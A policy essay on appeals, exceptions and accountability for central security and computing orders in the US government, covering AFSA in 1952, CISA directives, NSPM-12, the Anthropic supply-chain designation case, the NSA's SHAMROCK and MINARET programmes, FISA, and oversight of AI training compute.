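Compensating displaced researchers with money is awkward because they were granted computing time, and a loss such as a year's delay to a doctoral student's simulation has no obvious price. Repaying the time is simpler and usually more useful. In the example, the facility could return 12 million node-hours over three years by setting aside 5 per cent of the machine's time each year. This would leave less time for future applicants, who had no part in the emergency, but the reduction would be spread widely enough that few of them would lose a whole project.

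The agency that benefits should also pay something where it can. The Economy Act lets one federal agency buy services from another, so a health agency could use it to reimburse the Energy Department for electricity and staff. The department could use the money to rent cloud time for displaced projects that can run there. A charge would also make an agency think before it claimed an emergency. But an agency facing an epidemic may have no money to spare until Congress acts, so the work should begin before the departments settle the bill.

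## Appeals, exceptions and disputes between agencies

A sensible order can still damage systems that the official who issued it doesn't know about. Suppose CISA orders civilian agencies to disconnect every server that runs a flawed program, and one of those servers controls the drug pumps in a veterans' hospital. The hospital's engineers know this, but CISA probably does not, because an inventory lists the software on a server and not the patients who depend on it. An appeal lets the hospital tell someone who can change the order.

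Appeals also make strong central power easier for holders to accept. A holder that cannot object openly has a reason to resist quietly, for example by relabelling a machine or reporting unfinished work as complete. If it can appeal, it has less excuse for this, and the centre learns what it objects to.

An exception is a narrower remedy. The holder accepts the order but gets permission to leave out one system, usually for a limited time. An exception would be enough for the hospital, since the order may be right for every other server.

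### What the designer has to settle

Anyone designing an appeals process must decide who may appeal, who hears the appeal, how long it may take, whether the order is suspended in the meantime, and who has to prove what.

Allowing appeals only from agency heads filters out trivial complaints, but a junior engineer's good objection may never reach the agency head. The person who hears the appeal should have authority over both sides and should not have written the order. AFSA lacked such a person in practice, because the Joint Chiefs usually sent disputes back to the council that had caused them.

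Time limits for appeals have to fit the order. A week to file is reasonable for a new rule on encryption, but it is longer than the three days that CISA allows for fixing the most dangerous flaws. It makes sense for each side to prove what it knows best, so the centre should show that the threat is real and the holder should show what the order would damage.

### The rules of 1952

Truman's memorandum on communications intelligence provided two routes of appeal, according to the text in the National Security Council's file. Under one, only the chief of a service or the head of a civilian department could appeal to the defence secretary against instructions from the NSA's director. The memorandum set no deadline and did not suspend instructions during an appeal, so a listening station presumably had to obey them until the secretary decided.

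Taking disputes to the defence secretary worked better for the armed services than for civilian departments. He was the superior of both the Army's chief of staff and the NSA's director, so he had reason to care about the work of each. He was not responsible for the civilian departments, and he had chosen the director whose instructions they were disputing.

The other route was to appeal a vote of the intelligence board. On matters within the NSA's jurisdiction, a member on the losing side had seven days to appeal to a special committee made up of the secretaries of state and defence. Defence and civilian bodies had equal votes, so the board could tie. If it did, any member could appeal within seven days.

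The special committee's decision was final, but the committee had only two members, and the memorandum had no rule for breaking a tie between them. The NSA's director and the three services could appeal to the committee only with the defence secretary's approval, so they could not bypass him in a dispute within his department.

The stay favoured the defence department. An appeal suspended action only if the board had failed to reach a decision, or if the defence secretary's representative had voted against the decision and then appealed. Under the memorandum, an appeal by the State Department after losing a vote did not suspend action.

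As an exception, the defence secretary could, after consulting the secretary of state, declare that a matter needed immediate action. His own decision then applied until the appeal was over, and the appeal could go straight to the President. A defence secretary who lost a vote could therefore stop the board's decision by appealing, or impose his own in the meantime by declaring an emergency. This made some sense because his department had to carry out the work, but it let one party to the dispute decide whether the stay applied.

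When this special treatment was still a proposal, Canine suggested giving it to the director instead of the secretary's representative, since the director was immediately responsible. Truman's final text left it with the representative.

A later draft directive, which the NSA had in August 1953, was more generous to objectors (NSA 1953). It was for a similar board on communications security (protecting the government's own messages). Members would have had 15 days to appeal, and any appeal would have suspended the decision, though the draft kept the defence secretary's power to act in an emergency. Agencies without a seat could also have appealed, and they could have sent a representative when the board discussed something that directly concerned them.

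The difference may be due to the subject, since a bad decision about codes could leave an embassy unable to send a message, while one about interception wastes a listening station's time. Still, the draft would have let one dissenting department stop a decision that nine others supported. Like Truman's memorandum, it set a deadline for filing an appeal but not for deciding one, so an appeal could have held up the decision for months.

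### Who should have to appeal

Canine objected to unanimous voting largely because it left the majority, rather than the dissenter, to appeal. A majority that failed to persuade the last member could go to higher authority, but Canine thought it would be reluctant to do so, and that each department would therefore keep "virtual autonomy" over security rules that all of them depended on, such as those protecting intelligence sources. He wanted the dissenter to follow the rule and ask for relief.

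He was probably right about how officials behave. An appeal to a cabinet secretary takes effort and makes enemies, so most officials avoid it, and the side that has to appeal often loses by default. Where Truman kept the unanimity rule, a majority could only send its recommendation to the special committee, which did not have to act on it.

Canine's principle is strongest when one holder's lapse endangers the others, as when a leak exposes a shared source or an intruder moves from an unpatched server into other agencies' networks. It is weaker for allocation orders, because researchers who keep their time on a supercomputer do not put anyone else's machine at risk. There is therefore more reason to make the agency that wants the time justify its claim first.

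### Civilian agencies today

Congress did not create a formal appeal against CISA's orders. The closest thing to one is OMB's power to revise or repeal a binding operational directive, but the U.S. Code limits that power to directives that depart from OMB's own policies, principles, standards and guidelines. This might not help the hospital, because an order can follow every OMB policy and still stop the drug pumps. The Code does not set a deadline for agencies to complain, suspend the directive while OMB considers a complaint or require OMB to answer.

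An agency can also object that a directive conflicts with a NIST standard, but that ground does not cover damage to a mission.

Emergency directives are harder to challenge. OMB helps set the procedures for them and receives notice of each one, but the clause on revision and repeal does not mention them. The law requires CISA to choose the least intrusive means, and an agency could argue that it had not done so. The agency would have to make that argument to CISA itself or to the White House, because the secretary acts subject to the President's direction.

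In practice an agency will usually call CISA, whose guidance invites calls from agencies that would have severe difficulty with an update. CISA then decides on objections to its own order, which is a serious weakness if the two sides disagree about the danger. But a call is quick, and most objections are probably factual. CISA's engineers have no obvious reason to insist on the update once they hear about the drug pumps.

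### Exceptions for classified systems

For national security systems, the White House's *National Security Memorandum/NSM-8*, which Biden signed in 2022, let holders grant themselves exceptions. The head of an agency could exempt a system on grounds of unique mission needs if it fell into one of three groups:

- systems that supported military, intelligence or sensitive law enforcement work, if the requirements were impracticable or contrary to national security
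- systems whose connection with the US government was hidden, if the requirements would reasonably endanger that secrecy
- systems or software bought for research and testing on security flaws, and not meant for an agency's working networks

The agency head then had to notify the National Manager, describe the system, explain why the extra risk was acceptable and predict what would happen if an attacker got in. The head also had to attest that the agency had taken, or would take, every feasible step to reduce the risk. Each agency kept a list of its exceptions, and designated NSA staff had access to the list.

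These requirements forced an agency to think about the consequences before it exempted a system, but the agency needed no one else's approval. If the National Manager found the reasons inadequate, he could ask the agency head to report the disagreement to the defence secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, for "further consideration" of systems in their jurisdictions. A civilian department's classified system could fall outside both jurisdictions. The National Manager could bring in other agencies only after he had engaged the system's owner and they had jointly found a shared risk.

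This reversed Canine's standard, because the centre had to contest each exception. The arrangement is easier to defend for a spy's disguised laptop, whose purpose the agency may not want to explain, than for an ordinary classified email system. Under NSM-8, the opposite approach applied to one set of software rules. An agency that needed more time had to ask the National Manager for an extension and submit a plan for meeting the requirement.

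### What NSPM-12 leaves open

The White House dropped this procedure in NSPM-12 and did not provide for appeals. An agency's main recourse is the clause in section 9 against impeding its activities, but no one is appointed to decide whether that clause has been violated.

CNSS could fill much of the gap in its revised Directive 900, which National Law Review expected to set the procedural framework for the committee's later work. The new text, apparently still unpublished, could give an agency the right to be heard before a directive takes effect, bring back time-limited exceptions, and require an answer within a set number of days. But because CNSS can make rules only for itself, it could promise to reconsider its own directives but not create a right of appeal to a higher official.

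The policy coordination committee that NSPM-12 also set up has two defects as a place to take disputes. It is made up of representatives of the members and advisers of CNSS, under a chair from the National Security Council staff, so anyone appealing an order would face many of the offices that had issued it. Departments outside that group attend only if the chair invites them. The memorandum also gives the committee no express power to reverse a directive. The committee is probably useful mainly because it belongs to the National Security Council's system of committees, through which a dispute can rise to cabinet members and finally to the President.

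Agencies also have unequal recourse against an emergency directive from the National Manager. A defence agency can complain to the defence secretary, who is the National Manager's superior, but the State Department, which may be using the same vulnerable equipment, would have to go to the White House.

| Arrangement | Who may object | Who decides | Time limit for objecting | Whether the order applies meanwhile |
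|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSA instruction, 1952 | Service chief or department head | Defence secretary | None | Apparently yes |
| Board decision on NSA matters, 1952 | Any dissenting member | Secretaries of state and defence | 7 days | Yes, unless the defence secretary's representative appeals |
| Board decision on code security, 1953 draft | Any dissenting member, or an agency without a seat | The same two, sometimes with others | 15 days | No, except in an emergency |
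| CISA binding operational directive | No formal right | OMB, on policy grounds | None | Yes |
| NSM-8 exception, 2022 | Head of the agency | The same person | None in the memorandum | Not for the exempted system |
| CNSS directive, 2026 | No right in NSPM-12 | Unclear | Unclear | Apparently yes |

Some disputes concern the law rather than the merits of an order. A department might deny that its server is a national security system, or argue that section 9 forbids a particular disconnection. Agencies whose heads serve at the President's pleasure rarely sue one another over such questions, since the President could settle the dispute himself. Since 1979 an executive order has directed them to submit to the Attorney General any legal dispute they cannot resolve. The Attorney General can interpret section 9 neutrally in most cases, but not within days, and has no expertise in judging whether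 a server is safe.

### What contractors can take to court

Contractors have better access to the courts than agencies do, but they usually have to comply first. The standard disputes clause in federal contracts requires a contractor to keep working until the dispute is resolved. If it thinks an order goes beyond the contract, it does the work, submits a claim for the cost and waits for the contracting officer's decision. It can then appeal to a board of contract appeals within 90 days or sue in the Court of Federal Claims within a year.

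This works for disputes about money. A company that spends $200,000 on an unplanned repair can recover the money if it wins. It has less say before an order is issued, because under the U.S. Code the secretary need not notify private companies before issuing a binding operational directive. The procedures for emergency directives must at least provide for notice to third parties who might be affected.

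A supplier that the government excludes has a separate remedy under the supply chain security act of 2018. It has 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. The court can overturn the exclusion if it is arbitrary, unconstitutional or beyond the agency's powers, if the record does not substantially support it, or if officials skipped a required procedure. The court may consider classified evidence that the supplier cannot see.

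Judicial review of an exclusion is narrower than an appeal to a superior official. A defence secretary who hears an appeal from a service chief can overturn a decision because they prefer another course, whereas judges ask whether the official had a lawful and adequately supported reason. A court can therefore uphold an exclusion that the judges would not have chosen themselves.

### Anthropic and the defence department

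The main test of this remedy so far began with a disagreement about how the armed forces could use Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the defence department in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). That September the department insisted on being able to use Claude for all lawful purposes. The company says it agreed to drop all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

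After negotiations failed, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on 4 March 2026 in two notices under different laws (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). One notice relied on section 4713 of Title 41, the part of the 2018 act that lets the head of an agency exclude a supplier from that agency's purchases. The other relied on section 3252 of Title 10, which applies only to defence purchasing. Anthropic had to challenge the notices in different courts.

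| | Title 41, section 4713 | Title 10, section 3252 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | D.C. Circuit | Federal district court in San Francisco |
| Latest ruling | 25 September 2026: designation upheld, 2–1 | August 2026: designation struck down |
| View of the retaliation claim | Rejected | Accepted |
| Next step | Anthropic's request for a rehearing, undecided on 20 November | The ruling was still in effect on 25 September |

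The department won the most important practical point, because one valid designation is enough to keep Claude out of its systems. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the September ruling lets the department continue removing the models and barring contractors from using them in defence work. The ruling does not exclude Anthropic from the rest of the government.

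The judges disagreed about what counts as a supply chain risk. The act's definition covers the danger that someone will sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise manipulate" it. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, took those last words to include arranging, operating or controlling a product. Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, so the department could reasonably fear that the company would stop the model from doing things the department considered authorised. The majority saw no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

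Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a reason for blacklisting, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. Her view has some support in the law's wording, which lists "otherwise manipulate" alongside sabotage and malicious functions, hostile acts that a supplier would normally hide. The majority answers that a supplier's warning does not help a commander whose software refuses a task. That is true, but it applies equally to any product with a limit that the customer dislikes, and the customer can buy something else. Anthropic similarly argues that the ruling could reach every government contractor.

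The act lets an agency postpone the supplier's usual notice and chance to respond if national security is urgently at stake, and in this case Hegseth acted at once on that ground. According to Anthropic's petition, the majority treated any procedural failings as harmless because a hearing would not have changed his mind. This reasoning has some merit here, since the two sides had been negotiating for months and the department knew the company's position. But it is dangerous as a general rule, because the more firmly an official has decided in advance, the easier it is to show that a hearing would have been pointless.

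In San Francisco, however, Judge Rita Lin concluded from the same events that the government had acted from "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticising it, and not from any real reason to expect sabotage. The D.C. Circuit's majority said it did not dispute her conclusions, since its own reading of section 4713 did not require a bad motive on Anthropic's part. That may reconcile the two rulings on sabotage, but it does less to reconcile them on retaliation, which Lin found and the majority did not.

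On 13 October Anthropic asked the panel or the full D.C. Circuit to reconsider, complaining that the court had allowed the designation "without any pre-designation process" (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government replied on 18 November that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, and appeals courts refuse most such requests. The split between the judges and the breadth of the majority's definition are better reasons to think Anthropic's request might succeed.

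The defence department started removing Claude without waiting for any of this. Nearly seven months passed between the notices and the September ruling, and Anthropic says the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in business. Customers who left in that time may not return even if the company eventually wins.

### Whether to obey while the appeal is pending

A simple comparison helps to decide whether to grant a stay. The holder should obey first if the chance that the order is right, multiplied by the harm of delaying it, exceeds the chance that it is wrong, multiplied by the cost of obeying it. If p is the chance that the order is wrong, the holder should obey when:

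(1 − p) × daily harm of delay > p × daily cost of obeying

Suppose an order has a 20 per cent chance of being mistaken. Delaying a correct order would cost $10 million a day, and obeying a mistaken one would cost $3 million a day. The expected cost of a stay is $8 million a day (0.8 × 10), compared with $0.6 million (0.2 × 3) for obeying, so the holder should obey and appeal afterwards. With these costs, a stay would be worthwhile only if the order had more than a 77 per cent chance of being mistaken.

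Other orders give different answers. The figures below are invented, in millions of dollars a day.

| Order | Chance it is wrong | Harm of delay | Cost of obeying | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch a public server under attack | 20% | 10 | 3 | 8 to 0.6 | Obey first |
| Disconnect a benefits system over a flaw that nobody has exploited | 20% | 1 | 12 | 0.8 to 2.4 | Stay |
| Give half a supercomputer to a project that could start next month | 40% | 0.5 | 1 | 0.3 to 0.4 | Stay, by a small margin |

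The formula counts the cost of obeying only when the order is wrong. A correct order also interrupts work, so the cost of that interruption should be subtracted from the harm of delay. If the $10 million in the first example is the gross figure, obeying costs $3 million a day whether or not the order is right, and the comparison becomes $8 million to $3 million. Obeying is still the better choice, but by a much smaller margin.

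Most importantly, the sum leaves out irreversible harm. It compares daily losses as if the losing side could be compensated, but no one can compensate a patient who dies because a drug pump stopped, or undo the theft of an informant's name. Either side of a dispute may face such a loss. When a company asks for a stay, courts consider whether it would suffer irreparable harm as well as whether it is likely to win. An official who hears an appeal between agencies should do the same and give extra weight to whichever mistake he could not undo.

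Both sides can also manipulate the numbers. The holder knows what it would lose by obeying and has a reason to exaggerate the loss, while the centre has the intelligence about the threat and a reason to exaggerate the threat. Much of the harm from a delay may fall on other agencies, so the holder will tend to ignore it. An automatic stay makes this worse, because even a hopeless appeal then delays compliance. The person hearing the appeal should therefore make an initial decision on a stay within hours, using rough figures, and correct it when better ones arrive.

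Often he can suspend part of an order and leave the rest in force. If CISA wants an agency to disconnect a compromised server and wipe its disks, the agency can disconnect it immediately and wait for the appeal before wiping the disks. The hospital cannot safely switch off its pumps, but it can block the server's internet access that afternoon and have nurses ready to take over by hand while CISA decides on the rest of the order.

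## Holding the central authority and the holders to account

Suppose CISA refuses to exempt the hospital's server, the staff disconnect it as ordered, and a patient dies. CISA should answer for the death if it knew about the pumps. If the hospital instead ignores the order and an attacker reaches the pumps, the department that runs the hospital should answer for the attack. US law has detailed rules about agencies that fail to protect their systems but far fewer about a central authority that gives a bad order, especially for classified systems.

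### What an agency's head answers for

The U.S. Code section *Federal agency responsibilities* makes the head of each agency responsible for complying with CISA's directives and the standards for national security systems. The head must delegate authority to the chief information officer, who appoints a senior official to work mainly on security, but the head remains responsible.

Each agency reports every year on its security to OMB, DHS, GAO and several congressional committees. For each major incident, the agency must state in this report whether the affected systems met security requirements at the time, which can link a failure to carry out an order to the damage that followed. It must also notify Congress of a major incident within seven days of having good reason to think that one has occurred.

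Because agencies write these reports themselves, Congress also requires an independent evaluation every year. Under the U.S. Code's *Annual independent evaluation* (2023), a department's inspector general tests a sample of systems or has an outside auditor do it. The inspector general is an internal watchdog who reports to both Congress and the department's head. GAO must also evaluate agencies' security periodically, and its 2020 audit of DHS's directives examined DHS as well as the agencies.

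These checks are weaker for national security systems. Only an entity chosen by the agency's head, who is responsible for the systems' security, may evaluate them, and OMB receives only a summary of the evaluation. Limiting who reads the full evaluation is justified because details of a classified system's flaws would help an attacker, but that doesn't justify letting the agency's head choose the evaluator.

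Congress handled secrecy better when it dealt with exemptions. The U.S. Code's *National security systems* lets the head of an intelligence agency exempt a system from the National Manager's minimum requirements. The National Manager and the Director of National Intelligence must report every exemption and its justification to the congressional intelligence committees each year. NSPM-12 may have opened a gap in this reporting duty, which covers requirements "established by the National Manager", because CNSS now issues the standing rules. An agency could argue that an exemption from a CNSS directive need not be reported.

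The White House also told the National Manager to develop government-wide measures of how well agencies defend these systems. Such measures make agencies easier to compare, but they can mislead. Suppose one department updates 95 of its 100 classified systems and misses the five that carry its most sensitive messages. Another updates 80 of its 100 and misses only training machines. The first department scores higher but is in more danger. Weighting each system by the harm its loss would cause gives a better measure, though the department itself usually estimates that harm.

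### When someone else directs the system

An agency is legally responsible even for systems that another agency or a contractor manages for it. This is reasonable when the agency chose the manager and can replace it, but harder to justify when a central authority gives the orders.

Suppose the National Manager orders embassies to stop using an encryption device, and one of them then cannot send a warning about a coup. The secretary of state is responsible for the embassy's communications but did not decide to switch the device off. The NSA can reply that the embassy should have kept a spare. Both have a point, so neither is likely to accept the blame.

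The centre and the holders can reduce such arguments by agreeing in advance, in writing, who answers for what.

| What went wrong | Who should answer | Record that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The order was based on a mistaken view of the threat | The central authority | Its written reasons |
| The holder knew the order would do damage and kept quiet | The holder | Its reply to the order |
| The holder gave a warning and the centre insisted | The central authority | The warning and the answer |
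| The holder carried out a sound order carelessly | The holder, which may recover the cost from its contractor | Work logs |
| The holder asked for the money it needed and did not get it | Whoever refused the money | The request |

Holders could abuse this arrangement by objecting to every order, so that the centre always takes the blame. A warning should therefore count only if it names the system, the likely harm and when the harm would occur. The centre cannot act on a vague warning such as "This may affect operations", which is true of almost any order.

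### Fewer inspectors

The written record is useful only if someone reads it, and there are now fewer of the people who would normally do so. Newhouse's *Who watches the watchdogs?* (2026) reports that Trump has fired nearly 20 inspectors general. The Partnership for Public Service's *Oversight diminished* reports that the average inspector general's office in a Cabinet department has over 19 per cent fewer staff than in December 2024, and that three of these offices have lost at least a quarter of their staff.

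NOTUS's *From Watchdogs to ‘Lapdogs’* cites the Partnership's finding that these offices issued 15 per cent fewer audits and a quarter fewer investigative reports in the first half of the fiscal year than in the same months of 2020 to 2024. The figures cover every subject, so they do not measure the effect on cybersecurity work. Because the annual security evaluation is compulsory, offices will probably cut voluntary audits first, such as a study of whether a particular directive worked.

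DHS is the most important case because its inspector general also audits CISA. The White House's 2027 budget proposal would cut 85 posts and $8.1 million of contracted support, including cybersecurity testing, from that office, according to FedScoop's *White House wants to downsize DHS inspector general office*. The office had not posted its semiannual report for two cycles. The delay may be due to funding lapses or to the rule that the DHS secretary must sign off on the report before it goes to Congress. The proposed cuts may never happen, since Congress rejected many of the large agency cuts Trump proposed for 2026 (Government Executive, 2026).

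OMB sits on CNSS and oversees civilian departments' compliance, but it also controls the release of money to the council that trains the staff of inspectors general and runs their shared website. An auditor examining OMB's work on classified systems may therefore depend on OMB for support. *By leaving over 55% of presidentially appointed IG posts vacant*, from CREW, an advocacy group critical of Trump, reports that OMB decided to give the council no funding for the 2026 financial year.

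### SHAMROCK and MINARET

The NSA's history shows what a central authority can do when nobody outside examines its work. In August 1945 the Army's signals intelligence agency asked RCA, ITT and Western Union, which carried most international telegrams, to keep supplying copies of messages as they had under wartime censorship. The companies worried that this was illegal. Defense Secretary Forrestal assured them in 1947 that the government would not prosecute them, and his successor, Johnson, repeated the assurance in 1949.

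The NSA inherited the arrangement, known as SHAMROCK. At first analysts sorted paper copies, looking mainly for foreign governments' coded messages. When the companies began storing telegrams on magnetic tape in the 1960s, the NSA could copy the tapes and search them by computer for particular names. By the early 1970s its analysts were reviewing about 150,000 telegrams a month, many sent or received by Americans.

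The second programme, MINARET, searched without any judge's approval for people on lists supplied by other agencies, including the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), the CIA and the Secret Service. Early lists concerned travel to Cuba and threats to the President. In 1967 the Army asked whether foreign governments were influencing civil unrest and protests against the Vietnam War, and the lists grew to include protesters. General Lew Allen, the NSA's director, told the Senate in 1975 that about 1,650 American names had been on the lists between 1967 and 1973, and that the NSA had issued about 3,900 reports as a result.

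The programme's 1969 charter required staff to hide the NSA's part in it. Reports did not carry the agency's name or its usual serial numbers, so a search of the ordinary files would not have found them. According to an NSA history declassified further in 2013, the targets included Martin Luther King, Muhammad Ali and Senator Frank Church, who later led the Senate inquiry into the intelligence agencies.

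Some people outside the NSA knew about each programme. The NSA's director described the work on domestic intelligence to the defence secretary and the Attorney General in 1971, and MINARET continued for more than two years afterwards. It ended in 1973 after a new Attorney General, Elliot Richardson, questioned its legality. SHAMROCK lasted until May 1975, when the defence secretary stopped it as Congress began to investigate. Telling superiors was a poor safeguard because they wanted the information or had no reason to ask how the NSA got it.

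The Church Committee publicly described SHAMROCK in November 1975, over the Ford administration's objections, and published its main reports in April 1976. It called SHAMROCK "probably the largest governmental interception program affecting Americans ever undertaken". It found that no statute defined what the NSA could intercept. The agency still relied on Truman's memorandum and later executive directives, and Congress had no permanent intelligence committees to supervise it. The committee recommended a law limiting the NSA's powers and requiring warrants for monitoring Americans.

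### What the 1978 law changed

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 dealt with part of the problem. The government generally had to persuade a special court that a target was probably a foreign power or its agent before conducting electronic surveillance inside the United States for foreign intelligence. The Attorney General had to approve each application and report to the new intelligence committees. Officials who deliberately broke the rules could go to prison.

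Congress also let the Attorney General authorise surveillance at once in an emergency, but required an application to the court within 24 hours, a limit it later extended to seven days. Officials could therefore act as fast as before, but the court soon examined their reasons.

The Act left most interception abroad outside the court's control, and it did not guarantee that the executive would comply. In 2001 President George W. Bush secretly authorised the NSA to monitor some Americans' international communications without the court's orders, and the public learned of it only in 2005.

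More recent figures suggest that detailed rules and outside review can change behaviour. Section 702, added in 2008, allows surveillance of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. The FBI's searches of the collected communications for information about Americans fell from about 57,000 in 2023 to 7,400 in 2025, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026). The post supports the programme, but the numbers come from a staff report by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog. The board's staff thought the new rules were deterring unnecessary searches, but worried that agents might be avoiding proper ones too.

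The board's independence is now in dispute. Trump fired two of its members without cause (James, 2026, *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*). Their lawyer argued before the D.C. Circuit in November 2026 that Congress had meant to protect the board from presidential control (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump*). If the government wins, board members will know that the president could fire them for an unwelcome report.

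A security order is less dangerous than SHAMROCK, since requiring an embassy to update a server does not let anyone read private telegrams. But some orders require holders to install monitoring tools or send their logs to the centre, and those records can show which employee contacted an inspector general or a journalist. The centre should have to explain what it will collect, who may see it and when it will delete it.

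### Testing NSPM-12

CISA and the National Manager have very similar powers to issue emergency directives, so the protections that Congress wrote for CISA's directives in the U.S. Code's *Authority and functions of the Director and the Secretary* are a fair standard for the National Manager's.

| Check | CISA's emergency directives | The National Manager's emergency directives |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasons | Required | Not required by NSPM-12 |
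| Stated duration | Required | Not required by NSPM-12 |
| Protection of privacy and civil liberties | Part of the required procedures | Not mentioned for these orders |
| Report to Congress | Every year, by 1 February | Not required by NSPM-12 |
| Evaluation of the holders | Inspectors general or outside auditors | An entity that each agency's head chooses |
| Who assesses the results | Mainly CISA | Mainly the National Manager |

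NSPM-12 does not forbid the missing protections, and the NSA may provide some of them voluntarily. Congress also has other ways to learn about the agency's work. The law requires intelligence agencies to keep the intelligence committees informed of their intelligence activities, but it is debatable whether an order to repair the State Department's computers counts as one.

Most of these gaps would be easy to close without publishing anything. The National Manager could write a page of reasons before issuing an order, or within a day afterward if there was no time before. The order could expire after 30 days unless CNSS renewed it. Some OMB memoranda already have expiry dates, according to *Other IT Authorities*, a guide to federal technology policy. The intelligence committees could receive a classified copy within seven days, the limit that already applies when DHS uses its own tools on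 a civilian agency's network.

The assessment is harder to fix, because an overseer could consult three offices and hear from NSA staff in each. The National Manager issues emergency directives and supplies the permanent staff who support CNSS. He also develops the measures of success, assesses classified systems across the government and runs a technical centre that certifies their security. The chair of the policy committee above CNSS can ask him to find out how well agencies are complying. NSA employees may also work inside OMB when it checks civilian departments.

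The most likely danger is self-deception, because engineers who designed a remedy will check whether agencies installed it but may not ask whether it was the right one. In The Daily Beast's *Trump Is Turning Government Watchdogs Into MAGA Lapdogs*, a former chair of the inspectors general's council argues that officials who help carry out a policy cannot later judge it impartially. He was criticising inspectors general who had joined in their departments' campaigns, but his argument applies equally to the NSA.

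The National Security Council staff, the defence department and OMB provide some counterweight through their supervisory roles under NSPM-12. Complete separation would also be expensive, because few people outside the NSA have both the clearances and the skills to test these systems. A cheaper arrangement would let the NSA do most assessments while GAO or an inspector general repeated a small random sample. Differences between the two sets of results would alert CNSS to a problem. CNSS itself still needs oversight. One of its objectives under NSPM-12 is to represent the needs of classified systems' owners to Congress and the inspectors general, yet it is also supposed to discipline some of those owners.

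Employees can also provide information when formal checks fail. *NSA's non-disclosure agreements lack whistleblower-rights provisions* (Wagner, 2026) reported in August 2026 that an inspector general had found the agency's secrecy agreements omitted required language about employees' right to report wrongdoing. Employees have that right even if the agreement doesn't mention it, but an analyst who has signed a strict promise of silence may not know this, and MINARET depended on many people keeping quiet.

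### Secrecy and concentration

People who defend secret central orders have good arguments. Attackers can exploit a newly found flaw within hours, so delaying an order to consult can leave systems exposed. A public order to repair a particular device reveals to adversaries what the government uses and which machines may still be vulnerable. The NSA also has intelligence about attackers that it cannot share widely without revealing how it was obtained.

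These arguments support delaying an order's publication and limiting who can read it in the meantime, but they do little to justify keeping no record or never telling Congress. The danger of disclosure mostly disappears once agencies have repaired or replaced the equipment. CISA publishes many of its directives when it issues them and still protects agencies, although the machines it covers are generally less sensitive.

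Critics fear misuse, of which MINARET is a strong example. They also fear a single point of failure. One mistaken order can disable every machine that carries it out. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The theft of a central inventory could expose every holder at once. The centre can limit the damage from a mistaken order by testing it on a few systems first, and the damage from a theft by leaving detailed records with the holders, though both precautions slow its work somewhat.

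The NSA has a further conflict of interest because it breaks into foreign computers as well as defending American ones. If it reports a flaw to the manufacturer, it can no longer exploit that flaw. It reportedly used one in Windows for several years before telling Microsoft. After someone leaked the NSA's tool for exploiting the flaw, attackers used it in the WannaCry attack of 2017, which disrupted British hospitals. In 2013 a panel appointed by President Obama recommended moving the NSA's defensive work to a separate agency, but in 2016 the NSA instead integrated its offensive and defensive staff more closely. The agency's supporters reply that people who attack networks know best how to defend them. That is probably true of technical advice, but it is a weaker reason to give the same agency the power to issue orders and assess their results.

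There has been little public comment on the NSA's new role, and much of it comes from companies that sell security products to the government. In *Trump Signs National Security Memo to Bolster Military, Intelligence System Cybersecurity* (Alger, 2026), Marcus Fowler of Darktrace Federal saw potential challenges "around oversight, coordination" and the division of work with civilian agencies, while Kevin Greene of BeyondTrust welcomed "an enforceable chain of command" under CNSS and the NSA. Baidwan, the former DHS security chief, said in ExecutiveBiz's *Hemant Baidwan* that the memorandum "sharpens accountability". He and Greene are right that the holders' duties are clearer than before, but neither explains who would hold the NSA to account for a harmful order.

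Civil liberties groups have paid more attention to NSPM-11, the memorandum on AI. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) objects that the memorandum replaced a Biden policy whose accompanying framework prohibited some uses of AI and required extra scrutiny of others. It also criticises the memorandum for referring to the rights of American citizens, when the Constitution also protects other people in the country. The two memoranda affect the same agencies, so a model that reads an agency's logs could be subject to the security rules of one and the looser AI rules of the other.

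The NSA's responsibilities are still growing. In September 2026 it planned to reorganise into five mission centres, including ones for AI, China and cyber operations (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA plans major reorganization with new AI, China and cyber centers*). In October its Super Intelligence Security Center joined other agencies in advising organisations on how to handle AI incidents (NSA, 2026). Such advice needs fewer safeguards than an order. If the President later makes it compulsory, he should add the reasons, expiry dates and outside review at the same time, because an agency that already has the power will have little reason to ask for them.

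## Applying central direction to large AI training runs

Besides security and allocation orders, researchers and legislators have proposed using central direction to oversee the computing that developers use to train large AI models. A government already has considerable power over training runs on machines it owns or rents, but much less over runs in private data centres, where most of the largest ones take place.

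### Why proposals focus on training compute

A regulator who wants to know whether a company is building a powerful model could watch its data, algorithms, staff or computers. Data and algorithms are easy to copy and hide, but the computers are harder to hide because a very large training run occupies thousands of accelerators for months, in buildings that need as much electricity as a town.

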